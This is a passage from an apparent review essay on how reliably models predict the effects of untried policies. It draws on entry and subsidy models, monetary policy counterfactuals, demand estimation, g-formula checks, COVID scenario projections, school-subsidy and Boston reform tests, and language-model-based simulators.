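All three firms enter and leave equally often at every level of demand because their costs differ only by a refundable deposit, which doesn't affect these decisions. Suppose the true firm must pay an extra 104.5 when it enters. In any later period, it can either leave and collect 110, or stay, receive 5.5 in interest and keep its claim to the 110. The firm values a payment next period at 95% of the same payment now, so the deposit is worth 0.95 × 110 = 104.5 on entry and the firm breaks even on it. Staying is worth 5.5 + 104.5 = 110, the same as leaving. Adding this deposit to the true firm's costs produces the third row of the table exactly. A smaller deposit with the payments reversed produces the second.

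Now the government offers every entrant a subsidy of 0.9. Without the subsidy, a firm outside the market enters with a probability of 73.0% when demand is low. All three versions predict that the subsidy raises this to 80.3%. The analyst therefore predicts the effect correctly despite using the wrong costs, because the value of an extra 0.9 doesn't depend on the size of the deposit.

Suppose the government instead pays 10% of the entry cost. For the true firm this is the same policy, since 10% of 9 is 0.9, and the probability of entry is again 80.3%. In the version with an entry cost of 113.5, the subsidy is 11.35 and the predicted probability is 99.8%. In the version with an entry cost of −0.5, the policy takes 0.05 away from the firm, and the predicted probability falls to 72.5%. No amount of data on entry and exit would show which prediction is right.

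A model may also predict behaviour reliably but not welfare. If a profits tax reduces every receipt and cost, including the deposit, by a tenth, the three versions still predict the same behaviour by firms. But a firm already in the market loses a tenth of its deposit, and nobody knows how large the deposit is.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on American farmland. They estimated one model in two ways. The first assumes, as earlier work did, that keeping a field out of crops costs nothing beyond the forgone returns. The second replaces this assumption with data on farmland sale prices. In both versions, a 10% rise in crop returns increases cropland by about 5.7% in the long run. But when they simulated a rise in the cost of replanting crops, similar to a fertiliser tax, the first version predicted more cropland and the second predicted less.

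The first version leaves out the benefit of resting a field for a year, which restores nutrients and saves fertiliser, so it wrongly treats the tax as a subsidy. The researchers tested its assumption against the land prices and rejected it. But their own version must assume that a field's sale price equals its value to the owner.

### Reporting a range

If the data don't determine an answer, an analyst can still report every answer compatible with them. The econometrician Charles Manski has developed this approach, called partial identification, since about 1990. In the closure example, the range ran from zero to 67,155 infections averted.

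Further evidence or assumptions narrow the range. For example, if a survey of similar regions without the order shows that people's own caution lowered the growth rate by at least 0.05 a day, then the order accounts for at most 0.20 of the 0.25 fall and averted at most 37,706 infections. If an analyst adds assumptions one at a time and reports the range after each, readers can see how much each assumption narrows it and stop at the last one they find believable.

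*Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) examines this question using a policy comparison from Colombia. Das, Roberts and Tybout had earlier compared three export subsidies: topping up firms' export revenue, paying part of the fixed cost of exporting, and paying part of the cost of starting to export. They found that revenue subsidies brought in the most exports per peso spent and entry subsidies the fewest. To reach this result, they assumed that firms get nothing when they stop exporting, and that entry and fixed costs are the same in all market conditions.

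Kalouptsidi and colleagues used the same data on 64 knitting mills from 1981 to 1991 and started from much weaker assumptions. The table shows export revenue gained per peso of subsidy:

| | Costs are not negative | Also, entry pays off in the long run | Also, scrap values don't vary with market conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue subsidy | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Fixed cost subsidy | 11.6 to 17.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 11.9 to 12.6 |
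| Entry cost subsidy | 6.1 to 13.2 | 7.9 to 12.9 | 8.9 to 9.4 |

Every entry in the first row is a single figure because a revenue subsidy, like the fixed sum of 0.9 above, changes profits by an amount the analyst knows. Under the first assumption alone, fixed cost subsidies might be the best of the three. Adding the second assumption rules that out and puts revenue subsidies first. Second place remains undetermined until the third assumption is added, which the earlier study made in a stronger form.

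Scrap values might be higher for firms that export little. Entry subsidies would then draw those firms in and out of exporting while the successful exporters stayed, and the government would get more exports for its money. This can't happen if scrap values are the same in good and bad conditions. A government choosing between fixed cost and entry subsidies therefore has to make an assumption about what knitting mills recover when they stop exporting, and there are hardly any data on this.

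These ranges also leave out sampling error, which is large with 64 firms. Even with all three assumptions, the 90% confidence intervals are 11.0 to 13.7 for fixed cost subsidies and 5.0 to 13.6 for entry subsidies, so the data only weakly support the ranking of these two.

An assumption that decides one question may barely matter for another. Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated a market to examine how a subsidy that cuts the entry cost by 20% changes the share of time a firm is active. The true change is −6.4 percentage points, because cheaper re-entry makes firms leave more readily. With the first assumption alone, the estimated range is −12.4 to 0. Adding the second lowers the upper end to −3.4, which is enough to show that the subsidy reduces activity. Adding the assumption about scrap values, which decided second place in Colombia, lowers the upper end only a little further, to −4.2.

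### When past responses are enough for a new rule

Macroeconomists face a bigger gap between the question and the evidence, because they often want to know what would have happened under a different rule for setting interest rates. Since Lucas, the standard approach has been to build a complete model of households and firms, change the rule in it, and solve it again. In 2023 Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf proved that, for a broad class of linear models, an analyst can answer this question with only forecasts made under the existing rule and estimates of how the economy responds when the central bank departs from that rule.

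A one-period example with invented figures shows how this works. Under the present rule, forecasters expect an interest rate of 3% and output 2% below normal. Past surprises suggest that each extra point on the rate lowers output by 0.5%. The analyst wants to know what would happen if the bank followed a new rule, under which it cuts the rate from 3% by one point for every 1% that output is below normal. Let ν be the change in the rate relative to the forecast. Then

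rate = 3 + ν

output = −2 − 0.5ν

and the new rule requires rate = 3 + output. Substituting gives ν = −1.33, so the rate would be 1.67% and output 1.33% below normal. The analyst didn't need to know why output was low. Whatever caused it is already in the forecast, along with the effects of the old rule.

In reality there are many dates, and people respond to expected future rates as well as today's. The analyst therefore needs to know how a rate change announced today for any given future date affects the economy at every date. With those estimates, the analyst can find the path of announced departures from the old rule that makes the new rule hold at every date.

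The Lucas critique doesn't invalidate this method, because households and firms in these models respond to the interest rates they expect, not to the rule that produces them. Announced departures from the existing rule therefore have the same effects as a new rule if they produce the same expected path of rates. Lucas's own model falls outside this class because a new rule changes how strongly its sellers respond.

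Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026) showed in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals* that forecasts only have to be about as good as they would be with full information. This is less demanding than economists' usual assumption that the variables they observe are rich enough to reconstruct every shock that has hit the economy. Caravello and colleagues tested their result in a simulated economy with seven kinds of shock, using forecasts based only on interest rates, output and inflation. These three series can't recover all seven shocks, but the variance of the forecast errors was at most about 10% higher than with full information, and the predicted effects of a new rule were almost the same as the true ones.

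The result also gives people less reason to argue over which type of model to use. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (Wang, 2026) shows that two linear models give the same answer about an alternative interest rate path if they agree on how the economy responds to shocks and those responses don't change with the policy. This holds even if one model is a set of forecasting equations and the other a detailed theory.

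Wang also distinguished two ways of imposing such a path. In one, the central bank surprises people in every period. This requires little data, but for the reason Leeper and Zha gave, it is believable only for short and moderate interventions. In the other, the bank announces the whole path at the start. People's expectations then match what happens, but the analyst needs evidence on announcements about many dates.

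### Where the evidence on interest rates runs out

That evidence is mostly missing. Caravello and colleagues reviewed the measures economists use to isolate unexpected moves by the Federal Reserve and found that nearly all capture interest rate changes that fade fairly quickly. Even surprises in the Fed's forward guidance produced only slightly more persistent changes. The data therefore provide evidence about the effects of a brief rise in the rate, but little about the effects of one that lasts for years or starts years from now.

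Caravello and colleagues proposed using a structural model only to fill this gap. They rely on the data for short-lived changes and use the model to extrapolate from these to persistent ones. The model only has to describe how households and firms respond to interest rates. It can leave out the shocks that cause recessions and how the central bank has behaved, just as the treasury could study a price cap without knowing how buyers respond.

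To find out which parts of that description matter, they used four models. The first has a single representative household. The second has many households with different incomes and limited ability to borrow, a kind of model macroeconomists have worked on intensively in recent years. The other two are versions of these in which firms and unions pay less attention to the future when they set prices and wages, discounting an event s quarters ahead by a factor of 0.65^s. News about interest rates four years ahead therefore gets about a thousandth of its full weight.

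The researchers adjusted each of the four models to match the evidence on short-lived policy changes, and all four fit it about equally well. They then simulated announcing a policy change four years in advance. The result depended on whether the model included attention to the distant future, but hardly on whether it had one household or many. The available evidence can't distinguish the models with that attention from those without it, because it covers only short-lived changes, on which they agree.

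The researchers then used all four models to answer three questions. In each case the alternative policy was the one that best kept inflation on target, output near normal and interest rates steady, with equal weight on all three.

The first question was how much more stable the American economy would have been between 1960 and 2019. The table gives the volatility of each variable:

| | Inflation | Output | Interest rate |
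|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1.98 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| Alternative policy, estimated responses only | 1.80 | 2.15 | 2.84 |
| Alternative policy, four models | 1.63 to 1.68 | 1.54 to 1.80 | 3.50 to 3.75 |

Most of the gain in output stability already appears in the second row, which involves no extrapolation. This is because, when output has fallen, inflation has usually fallen only a little and the Fed has offset only part of the drop in output, while the estimates suggest that lower rates raise output with little effect on inflation.

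The second question was what the Fed would have done after 2008 if interest rates could have gone far below zero. The answer was a cut to about −5%, with a much smaller fall in output and somewhat higher inflation. Results from the four models were again very similar, and using the estimated responses alone led to broadly the same results. Since savers would turn to cash long before the rate reached −5%, the figure is best read as a measure of how much stimulus was missing. Caravello and colleagues take it as a sign that the Fed's other measures were too weak.

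The models disagreed on the third question, which concerned policy from the middle of 2021, when inflation was rising and forecasts suggested that it would stay high. In the models where firms look far ahead, the best policy was to set interest rates lower than forecast and promise high real rates (interest rates after inflation) in the distant future. Firms would hold down their prices immediately because they expected weak demand later, so inflation would fall with only a small loss of output. In the representative-household model where firms discount the future, that promise has almost no effect, and the best policy was to raise rates faster than forecast and accept lower output in return for slightly lower inflation. The estimated responses alone could not settle the question, because their range lay somewhere between these two cases.

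For a decision the Fed actually faced, two models that fit the evidence equally well gave opposite advice. Whether the model had one household or many made almost no difference. That finding applies to national totals and to models forced to match the same short-run evidence. A minister who wants to know which households lose from a rate rise would still need a model with many households. All four models share a basic account of how prices and wages adjust, so their agreement on the first two questions is partly built in. The similar answers from the estimated responses alone are more reassuring.

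### What a demand model assumes about every market

Economists who study competition use structural models of demand to predict outcomes in single markets, such as how much a particular product would sell in a particular city if its price rose. In *Reinterpreting demand estimation*, Chen (2025) translated the assumptions of the leading models into statements about potential outcomes and found that they impose a strong restriction, which Chen calls counterfactual homogeneity.

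Suppose that a brand of coffee costs 4 euros and has 30% of the market in each of two cities, and that the cities are alike in everything on record. But at 5 euros, its share would fall to 27% in one city, where people are attached to it, and to 15% in the other, where they aren't. The models rule this out, because in them two markets with the same sales at the same prices and product features must also have the same sales at every other price. They allow customers within a city to differ, but they don't allow the mix of customers to differ between cities in ways that the data don't show.

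Chen shows that these predictions are impossible without this restriction. To predict each city's sales at a new price exactly, the analyst needs a formula that turns the city's records into its sales at that price. The formula gives the same prediction for any two cities with the same records, so if its predictions are right for every city, those two cities must have the same sales at that price.

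Chen concludes that it is better to treat these predictions as extrapolations from average effects. In the example, the model would predict roughly the average of 27% and 15% for both cities, which may be a good estimate of the average but is wrong for each city. This bears on a dispute between two schools of economists, because defenders of structural models have often criticised the other school for learning only about averages. The first version of Chen's paper also has a more encouraging result, that a demand model can be right about the effects of prices even if it is wrong about the effects of product features, provided a weaker form of the restriction holds for prices alone.

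### The argument over questions outside the data

One approach, often called design-based, bases causal claims on experiments or on events that resemble them, such as a lottery or a law that changed on one side of a border. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke defended it in 2010. In a passage that Chen quotes, they complain that with demand models it is "hard to see precisely which features of the data drive the ultimate results". To learn whether a merger raises prices, they would rather examine what happened to prices after past mergers. They accept that every such finding is local to a time and a place, so they recommend collecting more findings from other times and places and being cautious about drawing conclusions beyond them.

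Defenders of structural work reply that the average effects estimated by the other school cannot answer many policy questions. Steven Berry and Philip Haile, whose models Chen analyses, call these effects "a compromise poorly suited to the economic questions that motivate demand estimation". Michael Keane, replying to Angrist and Pischke in the same journal issue, holds, like Haile and Lewbel, that even an experiment needs prior assumptions. He adds that structural researchers at least write theirs down.

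Kenneth Wolpin has argued that theory can show that a policy nobody has tried is equivalent to something people have already experienced. He and Petra Todd applied this idea to paying families to keep their children in school. Suppose a family earns 100 a week and its child could earn 30. The family has 100 if the child goes to school and 130 if the child works. A school payment of 10 would change these amounts to 110 and 130. A family that earns 110 and whose child could earn 20 already faces exactly this choice. An analyst can therefore predict the effect of the untried payment by comparing school attendance in the two kinds of family.

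The comparison relies on two theoretical assumptions. First, parents care only about how much money they have, and do not take a government payment as a signal that schooling is valuable. Second, children's wages are not higher in places where parents care less about school. Angrist and Pischke would probably worry about the second assumption. But a reader can decide whether to believe these two assumptions, which is much harder to do with an opaque model of hundreds of equations.

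John Rust, who built some of the first dynamic models of choice, agreed in his review of Wolpin's book that empirical work is needlessly limited without theory. He also listed the limits of working with theory. There may be no parameters that stay fixed under every policy. Realistic models can be too large to compute. Rival theories often fit the same behaviour, so researchers choose between them by adding convenient assumptions.

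Rust's own best-known study is an example of the last problem. It modelled when a bus company replaces its engines and predicted how many the company would replace at different replacement costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) show that if replacement costs change by a percentage, as they might when mechanics' wages rise, the company's past behaviour doesn't determine how many engines it would replace. Rust got his prediction by assuming that replacing an engine costs the same whatever its mileage, and that running a bus with a new engine costs nothing.

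As structural researchers argue, a question outside the observed range can't be answered without theory, and a central bank that has to set its rate this month can't wait for more findings. But the critics are right that such an answer may come almost entirely from the theory. For inflation in 2021, it came from an assumption about how far ahead firms look. Caravello and colleagues conclude that economists should now try to estimate the effects of interest rate changes that are delayed or last for years. Such evidence would extend the range that the data cover and show which of their models extrapolates correctly.

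## How often have simulated contrasts matched what happened?

Caravello and colleagues' models disagreed about 2021 even though they fitted the evidence equally well. Yet analysts tend to defend a model by showing that it reproduces the past. A more direct check is to compare the simulated difference between two policies with a measured real-world difference. Few studies have done this, and their results are mixed.

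### Fit to history and error in the contrast

If a model's error is e₀ under the policy that was in force and e₁ under the alternative, the error in its contrast is e₁ − e₀, but we can measure only e₀ from the historical record. If schools stayed open and the ministry's model predicts 5,000 too few deaths both with schools open and with schools closed, it fits the record badly but estimates the lives saved by closure exactly. If its prediction is correct with schools open but 5,000 deaths too low with schools closed, it fits the record perfectly but overstates the lives saved by 5,000.

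Users of the g-formula can check e₀ by simulating the natural course, in which nobody intervenes, and comparing it with the records. *Reassessing the Link between Airborne Arsenic Exposure among Anaconda Copper Smelter Workers* reports a close match, but adds that a model that underestimated heart disease only among unexposed workers would exaggerate the harm from arsenic.

An invented example shows how a model can closely match past outcomes and still misjudge the effect of an intervention. Of 2,000 workers, 1,900 breathe arsenic and 20% of them die of heart disease. The other 100 don't breathe it, and 15% of them die, so there are 395 deaths in all. A model that puts the risk for unexposed workers at 10%, and gets everything else right, predicts 390 deaths, a gap few analysts would worry about. But if the two groups are otherwise alike, removing the arsenic would cut deaths by 95, from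 395 to 300. The model predicts a fall of 190, from 390 to 200, which is twice the true effect. The error grows because the mistaken 10% applies to only 100 people in the historical run but to all 2,000 in the run without arsenic.

In *Evaluating natural course performance in parametric g-formula*, Lu, Picciotto and colleagues (2024) studied 9,288 workers who had breathed metalworking fluids at a General Motors plant in Detroit. They wanted to know how a limit on exposure would have changed deaths from cardiovascular disease. They wrote 20 versions of the g-formula's regressions, with the same variables in the same order but different mathematical forms.

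Seventeen of the 20 versions reproduced the observed cardiovascular deaths well. But the limit's estimated risk ratio ranged from 0.92 to 1.04 across all 20, so the limit might prevent 8% of these deaths or add 4%. One of the worst versions matched the deaths closely, but its simulated workers had far less exposure than the real ones. A limit changes little for workers already below it, so this version can't estimate what the limit would do.

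Lu and colleagues then ranked the versions by how well they reproduced every variable over time, including exposure and the date when people left work. Among the best versions, the risk ratio at age 60 ranged only from 0.96 to 0.98. Checking every variable is therefore a much stricter test than checking the outcome alone, although it still can't detect an error that all the versions share. None of the 20 versions includes smoking, so if heavy smokers tended to work in the dustier jobs, all of them could give similar but wrong ratios.

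Most published studies do not fully check their simulations against the records. Lu and colleagues reviewed 86 applications of the g-formula and found that 23 reported no comparison with the records and only 25 compared every variable at every date. The Akaike information criterion, a standard score for choosing between regressions, was not a substitute for this check in the car workers' data, where the version with the best total score matched history worst overall.

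### Copies that fail under a new policy

Nobody knows the true effect of the limit in the car workers' data. Researchers can avoid this problem by treating one simulator as the real world and testing how well a simpler model imitates it. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) does this with a simulated epidemic on a grid, where each cell is a person who can catch the infection from neighbouring cells. A lockdown sets the chance of transmission to zero for a few time steps.

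Large agent-based models are slow to run, so analysts often train a fast imitation, called a surrogate, on their output. Dyer and colleagues trained three kinds. One used the classical epidemic equations, another used a neural network, and the third passed the output of the equations through a network. They trained each kind twice, once on runs with no lockdown and once on a mixture that included lockdowns. The table shows each surrogate's average error on new runs, where lower is better:

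| | Tested without lockdowns, trained without them | Tested without lockdowns, trained with them | Tested with lockdowns, trained without them | Tested with lockdowns, trained with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 4.4 | 18.4 | 22.4 | 8.2 |
| Neural network | 2.9 | 4.1 | 49.4 | 3.5 |
| Equations plus network | 2.5 | 3.6 | 18.5 | 3.4 |

An analyst who tested surrogates only on epidemics without lockdowns would choose one trained only on such epidemics, because all three kinds had lower errors on those tests when trained that way. The analyst would also prefer the neural network, with an error of 2.9, to the plain equations, with an error of 4.4. When the tests include lockdowns, the neural network trained without them has the largest error of the six surrogates, 14 times that of the same network trained with them.

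The errors can reverse the direction of an effect. In one example, the combined surrogate trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily raise infections, which is impossible in the original simulator because nobody can catch the infection during a lockdown. Transmission had never changed partway through any of the surrogate's training runs, so nothing in its training had penalised a wrong response to such a change.

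A model fitted to real records from a period when policy didn't change has much the same problem. Dyer and colleagues could repair their surrogates because they could run as many simulated lockdowns as they liked, but a health ministry can't impose repeated lockdowns on its country to correct a model.

### Judging a projection for a world that never arrived

When a policy does change, events provide new evidence, but they seldom follow any of the scenarios exactly. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, split the gap between a projection and the event into two parts:

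projection − event = model error + scenario deviation

Model error is the projection minus what would have happened if the scenario had come true. Scenario deviation is what would have happened in that scenario minus what did happen.

Suppose a model projects 10,000 hospital admissions if half the population is vaccinated. Coverage reaches only 40%, and there are 10,000 admissions. If 50% coverage would have led to 8,000 admissions, the model's error was 10,000 − 8,000 = +2,000, and the scenario deviation was 8,000 − 10,000 = −2,000. The projection matches the observed count only because the two cancel. Howerton and Lessler therefore propose adding the absolute sizes of the two parts, which gives a total error of 4,000 here.

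They argue that model error matters most, because people make decisions by comparing the scenarios as the modellers specified them. It is also the harder part to measure. Analysts can rerun the model at 40% coverage and compare the result with the 10,000 admissions, but that gives the error at 40%, and two models with the same error there can have quite different errors at 30% and 50%. Howerton and Lessler describe three ways to estimate the error in the scenarios themselves:

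1. Evaluate only the projections whose scenario came close to reality, and treat the remaining scenario deviation as negligible.
2. Rerun the model for each place at the coverage that the place actually reached. Fit a curve showing how the error varies with coverage, and read off the error at 30% and 50%.
3. Fit a curve showing how real outcomes vary with coverage across places. Use it to estimate what would have happened at 30% and 50%, and subtract that from the projections.

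To compare the methods, they simulated outbreaks in 50 places, so they knew the true outcomes. Vaccine coverage in each place varied randomly between 30% and 50%, while the projections assumed exactly 30% or exactly 50%. The projection models had roughly the right structure but were wrong about how fast the infection spreads.

Matching each place to its nearest scenario gave biased estimates of the error in both scenarios. Places matched to the 30% scenario all had vaccination coverage of at least 30%, so their outbreaks were smaller than the scenario implied and the projections looked too high. Places matched to the 50% scenario all had coverage of at most 50%, so the projections looked too low. Together, these biases would make even a perfect model seem to exaggerate the benefit of vaccination.

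In 14 of 20 combinations of model and scenario, a statistical test detected no difference between the true distribution of errors and the one estimated from reruns. Estimating the missing outcomes achieved this in 10 of 20. That method worked poorly where the infection spread fastest, because the benefit of vaccination there doesn't follow a simple curve. Reruns handle this better because an epidemic model already includes how immunity builds up in a population.

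Modellers who rerun a model after the events may let their knowledge of what happened improve the result. Howerton and Lessler suggest guarding against this by building, before the events, a simple formula that predicts what each model would project at any coverage. Despite the scores, they would usually estimate the missing outcomes, because analysts can then use established methods of causal inference, but they recommend using both approaches where possible.

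The test was easier than it would be with real data, because coverage varied at random across the 50 places and so was unrelated to anything else that affects an outbreak. Real regions with high vaccine uptake may also have older or more cautious populations. Estimating what would have happened at another level of coverage then requires the conditions discussed earlier for the g-formula, starting with exchangeability. This method is least helpful for the contrasts that most need checking, because analysts can use it only where they can already estimate from the data roughly what the intervention did.

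### Nearly two million pandemic projections

The largest evaluation of scenario projections in epidemiology so far is *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023). It covers nearly 1.8 million national and state projections of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, which the Hub published in 14 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected the same four scenarios for 12 to 52 weeks ahead, and the Hub pooled their results.

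Most rounds combined high and low values of two assumptions, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a variant. The two values were meant to bracket reality, and they did so for 14 of the 19 assumptions that could be checked against data. But new variants that no scenario had anticipated disrupted 7 of the 14 rounds. They arrived a mean of 22 weeks and a median of 16 weeks into the projection period.

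Howerton and colleagues dropped the weeks after such a variant took over, kept the scenarios closest to reality, and counted how often the event fell inside the 95% interval:

| | Pooled projection | Typical single model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% |

The pooled 95% intervals missed about one event in five, whereas reliable ones would miss one in 20, so the article's abstract is generous in calling their coverage "near target levels". The typical single model's intervals missed more than half the time, even after the evaluators removed the weeks when the scenarios were plainly wrong.

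The pooled projections scored better than a simple rule that cases, admissions and deaths will stay at their current level, by 46% for cases, 39% for admissions and 58% for deaths. The score penalises both misses and unnecessarily wide intervals. The projections did worse than four-week-ahead forecasts, as expected, because those forecasts usually had more recent data. The pooled projections were also poor at anticipating turns in the epidemic. Of the weeks when numbers were rising, they identified 24% as rising and mistook 23% for falling.

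The Delta wave in 2021 shows that projections can fail even when the scenarios behind them are about right. The scenarios set before the wave bracketed most estimates of how transmissible the variant was, but the projections missed the wave's size and timing. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes, including vaccine protection that faded faster than expected and changes in people's behaviour during a lull in cases. For the first Omicron wave, the scenarios were again about right, and the projections followed the wave closely for three months. The evaluators say they don't fully know why.

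Almost all of this evidence tests levels rather than differences between policies. One comparison comes closer to testing differences. If the models had been well calibrated, the scenarios nearest to reality should have scored best, but they did so in only 24 of 42 combinations of round and outcome. In the others, a scenario further from reality or a period after an unexpected variant scored better. This is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the differences between scenarios were wrong. If all the projections in a round are too low, the most pessimistic scenario will fit best even when the gaps between scenarios are right.

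The evaluation also uses nearest-scenario matching, the method that performed worst in Howerton and Lessler's later test. Its coverage figures therefore combine model error with any remaining difference between the matched scenarios and what actually happened, so the true model error could be larger or smaller.

Officials used the projections mainly for decisions that depend on differences between scenarios. Two rounds directly informed the decision to recommend updated boosters to a wide range of ages from September 2022, for which the relevant figure was how many admissions wider vaccination would prevent. Howerton and colleagues say they did not try to assess how well the Hub predicted such differences. They also lacked the data to judge which scenario assumptions about restrictions, such as compliance with distancing rules, were closest to what happened. After nearly two years of projections,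 there was still no direct measure of how well the Hub had predicted the effect of any policy.

### A school subsidy with a control group

An experiment can supply that measure. In the late 1990s Mexico's PROGRESA programme began paying poor families whose children attended school. The government introduced it as a randomised experiment, so the difference between the treatment and control groups shows its effect. In theory, as described earlier, a subsidy resembles a fall in what a child could earn by working, which suggests that economists could have predicted this effect without observing any payments.

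Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, built a model of how parents decide about having children and sending them to school. They estimated it using only data from before the programme began, when neither the control group nor the treatment group had received a subsidy. They then simulated the programme, compared the simulated effects with the experimental ones, and report that the predicted impacts track the measured ones.

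This tests the contrast itself, because the experiment supplies an estimate of Y(g₁) − Y(g₀) that was not used to fit the model. The model's success depended on families already facing different amounts of forgone earnings. For a programme that worked by changing parents' opinion of schooling, there would have been no such variation to fit the model to.

A more precise experiment is a stricter test of a model. Suppose a trial finds that a subsidy raises attendance by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2. Predictions of 2 points and 8 points are both within two standard errors of that result, so the trial rejects neither, even though one is four times the other. When researchers report that a model agrees with an experiment, readers need to know how large a disagreement the experiment could have detected.

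Wolpin and Todd also simulated other subsidies and longer-term effects that the experiment could not show. The model's agreement with the experiment makes those simulations more credible, particularly for payments of a similar kind and size. It provides less support for simulated effects that develop over many years, such as parents having fewer children, because families' responses during a short experiment may not last.

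### A reform in Boston

Economists have also tested models on policies that a government applied to everyone. In 2013, Boston's public schools considered several plans to change which schools a family could apply to. At the request of the mayor and the school district, Parag Pathak and Peng Shi forecast each plan's effects with discrete choice models, which predict the option a person will pick from a list. Their work led the city to adopt a plan that changed the options of thousands of applicants. Before the change took effect, Pathak and Shi updated their forecasts and described what they were predicting, so they couldn't adjust the test to suit the outcome.

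Pathak and Shi (2021), in *How well do structural demand models work*, found that the choice models did not consistently beat a much simpler heuristic, mostly because of errors in predicting applicants' characteristics, which were an input to the models. When given the correct characteristics, the choice models consistently beat the heuristic.

Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40% of families living near a school will choose it. Analysts expect 300 such families to apply, so they forecast that 120 will choose the school. If 450 apply, 180 choose it, and the forecast is a third too low even though the model predicted families' choices correctly. In Howerton and Lessler's terms, the error comes from the scenario.

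Pathak and Shi also re-estimated the choice models with data from after the reform. The models did not become significantly more accurate, which suggests that the reform left families' preferences much the same. Economists seldom get such direct evidence of invariance. But this evidence comes from a change in the list of schools on offer, so it doesn't show that preferences would stay the same if a reform changed the schools themselves.

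The Boston test was a success for economists who want to know whether choice models describe how families choose. But the school district needed to know how many children would want places at each school, and for that purpose the mistaken forecast of who would apply did as much damage as a wrong choice model would have. If the district was choosing between plans, some of the error may have cancelled out, because the same forecast was used to simulate every plan. The test can't show whether it did, because Boston adopted only one plan.

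Mergers offer economists a similar opportunity, because many go ahead and each changes the ownership of particular products on a known date. To simulate a merger, an economist estimates how buyers switch between brands, infers each firm's costs from its present prices, and calculates what prices would be if two of the brands came under one owner. If the simulation predicts a price rise of 6%, but prices rise by only 2% relative to similar markets without a merger, the model of demand or the assumption about how firms compete may be wrong. The merged firm may also have cut its costs, for example by closing a warehouse, while the simulation kept costs the same.

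A retrospective study can separate these explanations as Pathak and Shi did, by putting the actual costs into the model and running it again. If the new run gives 2%, the result is consistent with the model's account of pricing. The competition authority still relied on a wrong prediction of 6%, and it would need a better forecast of costs to avoid the same mistake next time.

### Simulators that use language models

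Some researchers now use a language model to decide what each simulated person writes or does. The problems described earlier also apply to these simulators. Their output can look very convincing, which is a kind of fit, but a believable argument between two simulated users is not evidence about how often a new rule would prevent such arguments.

Goyal and Chandrasekharan, who describe contrasts from such simulators as conditional on the simulator, give an example with hypothetical figures. Researchers simulate 1,000 discussion threads with and without a bot that responds to the first uncivil message. Without the bot 30% of threads escalate into severe harassment, and with it 8% do. If the bot never makes a thread worse, then of the threads that escalate without it, the share that it would have kept civil is

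1 − 0.08/0.30 = 73%

Goyal and Chandrasekharan call this the probability of necessary causation. It is useful to a moderator who wants to know whether a particular quarrel was avoidable. A platform designer might instead ask what share of the threads that stay civil with the bot would have escalated without it, which is 1 − 0.70/0.92 = 24%.

Both results depend on the simulated rates being close to the real ones. Past records could confirm the simulated 30% rate without the bot, but not the 8% rate with it, because no real thread has had the bot. If the real rate with the bot were 20%, the reduction would be 1 − 0.20/0.30 = 33% rather than 73%, even if the simulator had reproduced the site's history perfectly.

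Goyal and Chandrasekharan therefore judge a simulator adequate only if both rates are close to the real ones for the intervention in question. They list calibration against real interventions as future work. Researchers have already measured the effects of banning communities and of explaining to users why a post was removed, and those results could be used for calibration. But the results may have been in a language model's training data, so the model may reproduce them without being able to predict the effects of a new intervention. A strict test would use interventions whose results were published after the model was trained.

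*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of the American economy that shows the same gap between levels and responses. Its households are neural networks trained on a national spending survey, and a language model is used only as a policymaker that sets taxes. For families from 2020 to 2024, who were not in the training data, the simulated distribution of household spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9%.

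The results for individual families are weaker. The error in predicted spending was 0.55 of the standard deviation of spending, so the predictions account for about 70% of the variation between families. For changes in a family's spending, the error was 0.88 of the standard deviation of those changes, so the predictions account for only about 22% of the variation. For changes in working hours, they account for about 11%.

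The errors behind the 70% and the 22% are identical. The network starts from what a family spent at an earlier interview and predicts the change, so any error in the predicted change is the same error in the predicted final level. Differences in spending between families mostly persist, which makes the levels easy to predict, but a policy simulation relies on the changes.

The same pattern appears in a milder form in the forecasts for the whole economy. Starting from 2014, the simulator predicted the level of output in 2020 to 2024 better than an established economic model did, with an error of 2.45 against 3.69. For yearly growth in output, the two were about equal, at 2.71 and 2.66. Neither model predicted the contraction of 2020. When Mi and colleagues added the pandemic's shock to working hours, their simulator did reproduce the fall in output and spending, so the right input improved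 the simulation, as it had in Boston.

To assess the model's policy contrasts, Mi and colleagues simulated extra government borrowing and compared the response with that of the established model. Some short-run responses agreed, including higher consumption and lower investment. Agreement between two models doesn't show that either is right, and Mi and colleagues say that such comparisons "do not identify real-world causal effects".

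The language model also used the simulator as a planning tool. When it tested tax policies in simulation before choosing, simulated GDP in 2025, with the epidemic shock included, was 10.29% higher than when it chose directly. Nobody has applied these taxes to a real economy. If the simulator overstates the benefit of some policies and understates that of others, a search for the highest simulated GDP will tend to pick the overstated ones, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

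## What uncertainty belongs around a simulated contrast?

Few simulated contrasts are ever tested against an experiment like the school subsidy experiment in Mexico, so the people who use them have to judge how wrong they might be. Error can come from at least five sources: chance in the simulation, the parameter values, the attribution of past changes, the structure of the model, and the gap between the simulated policy and what officials would do. A published interval usually covers only some of these.

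### Five layers

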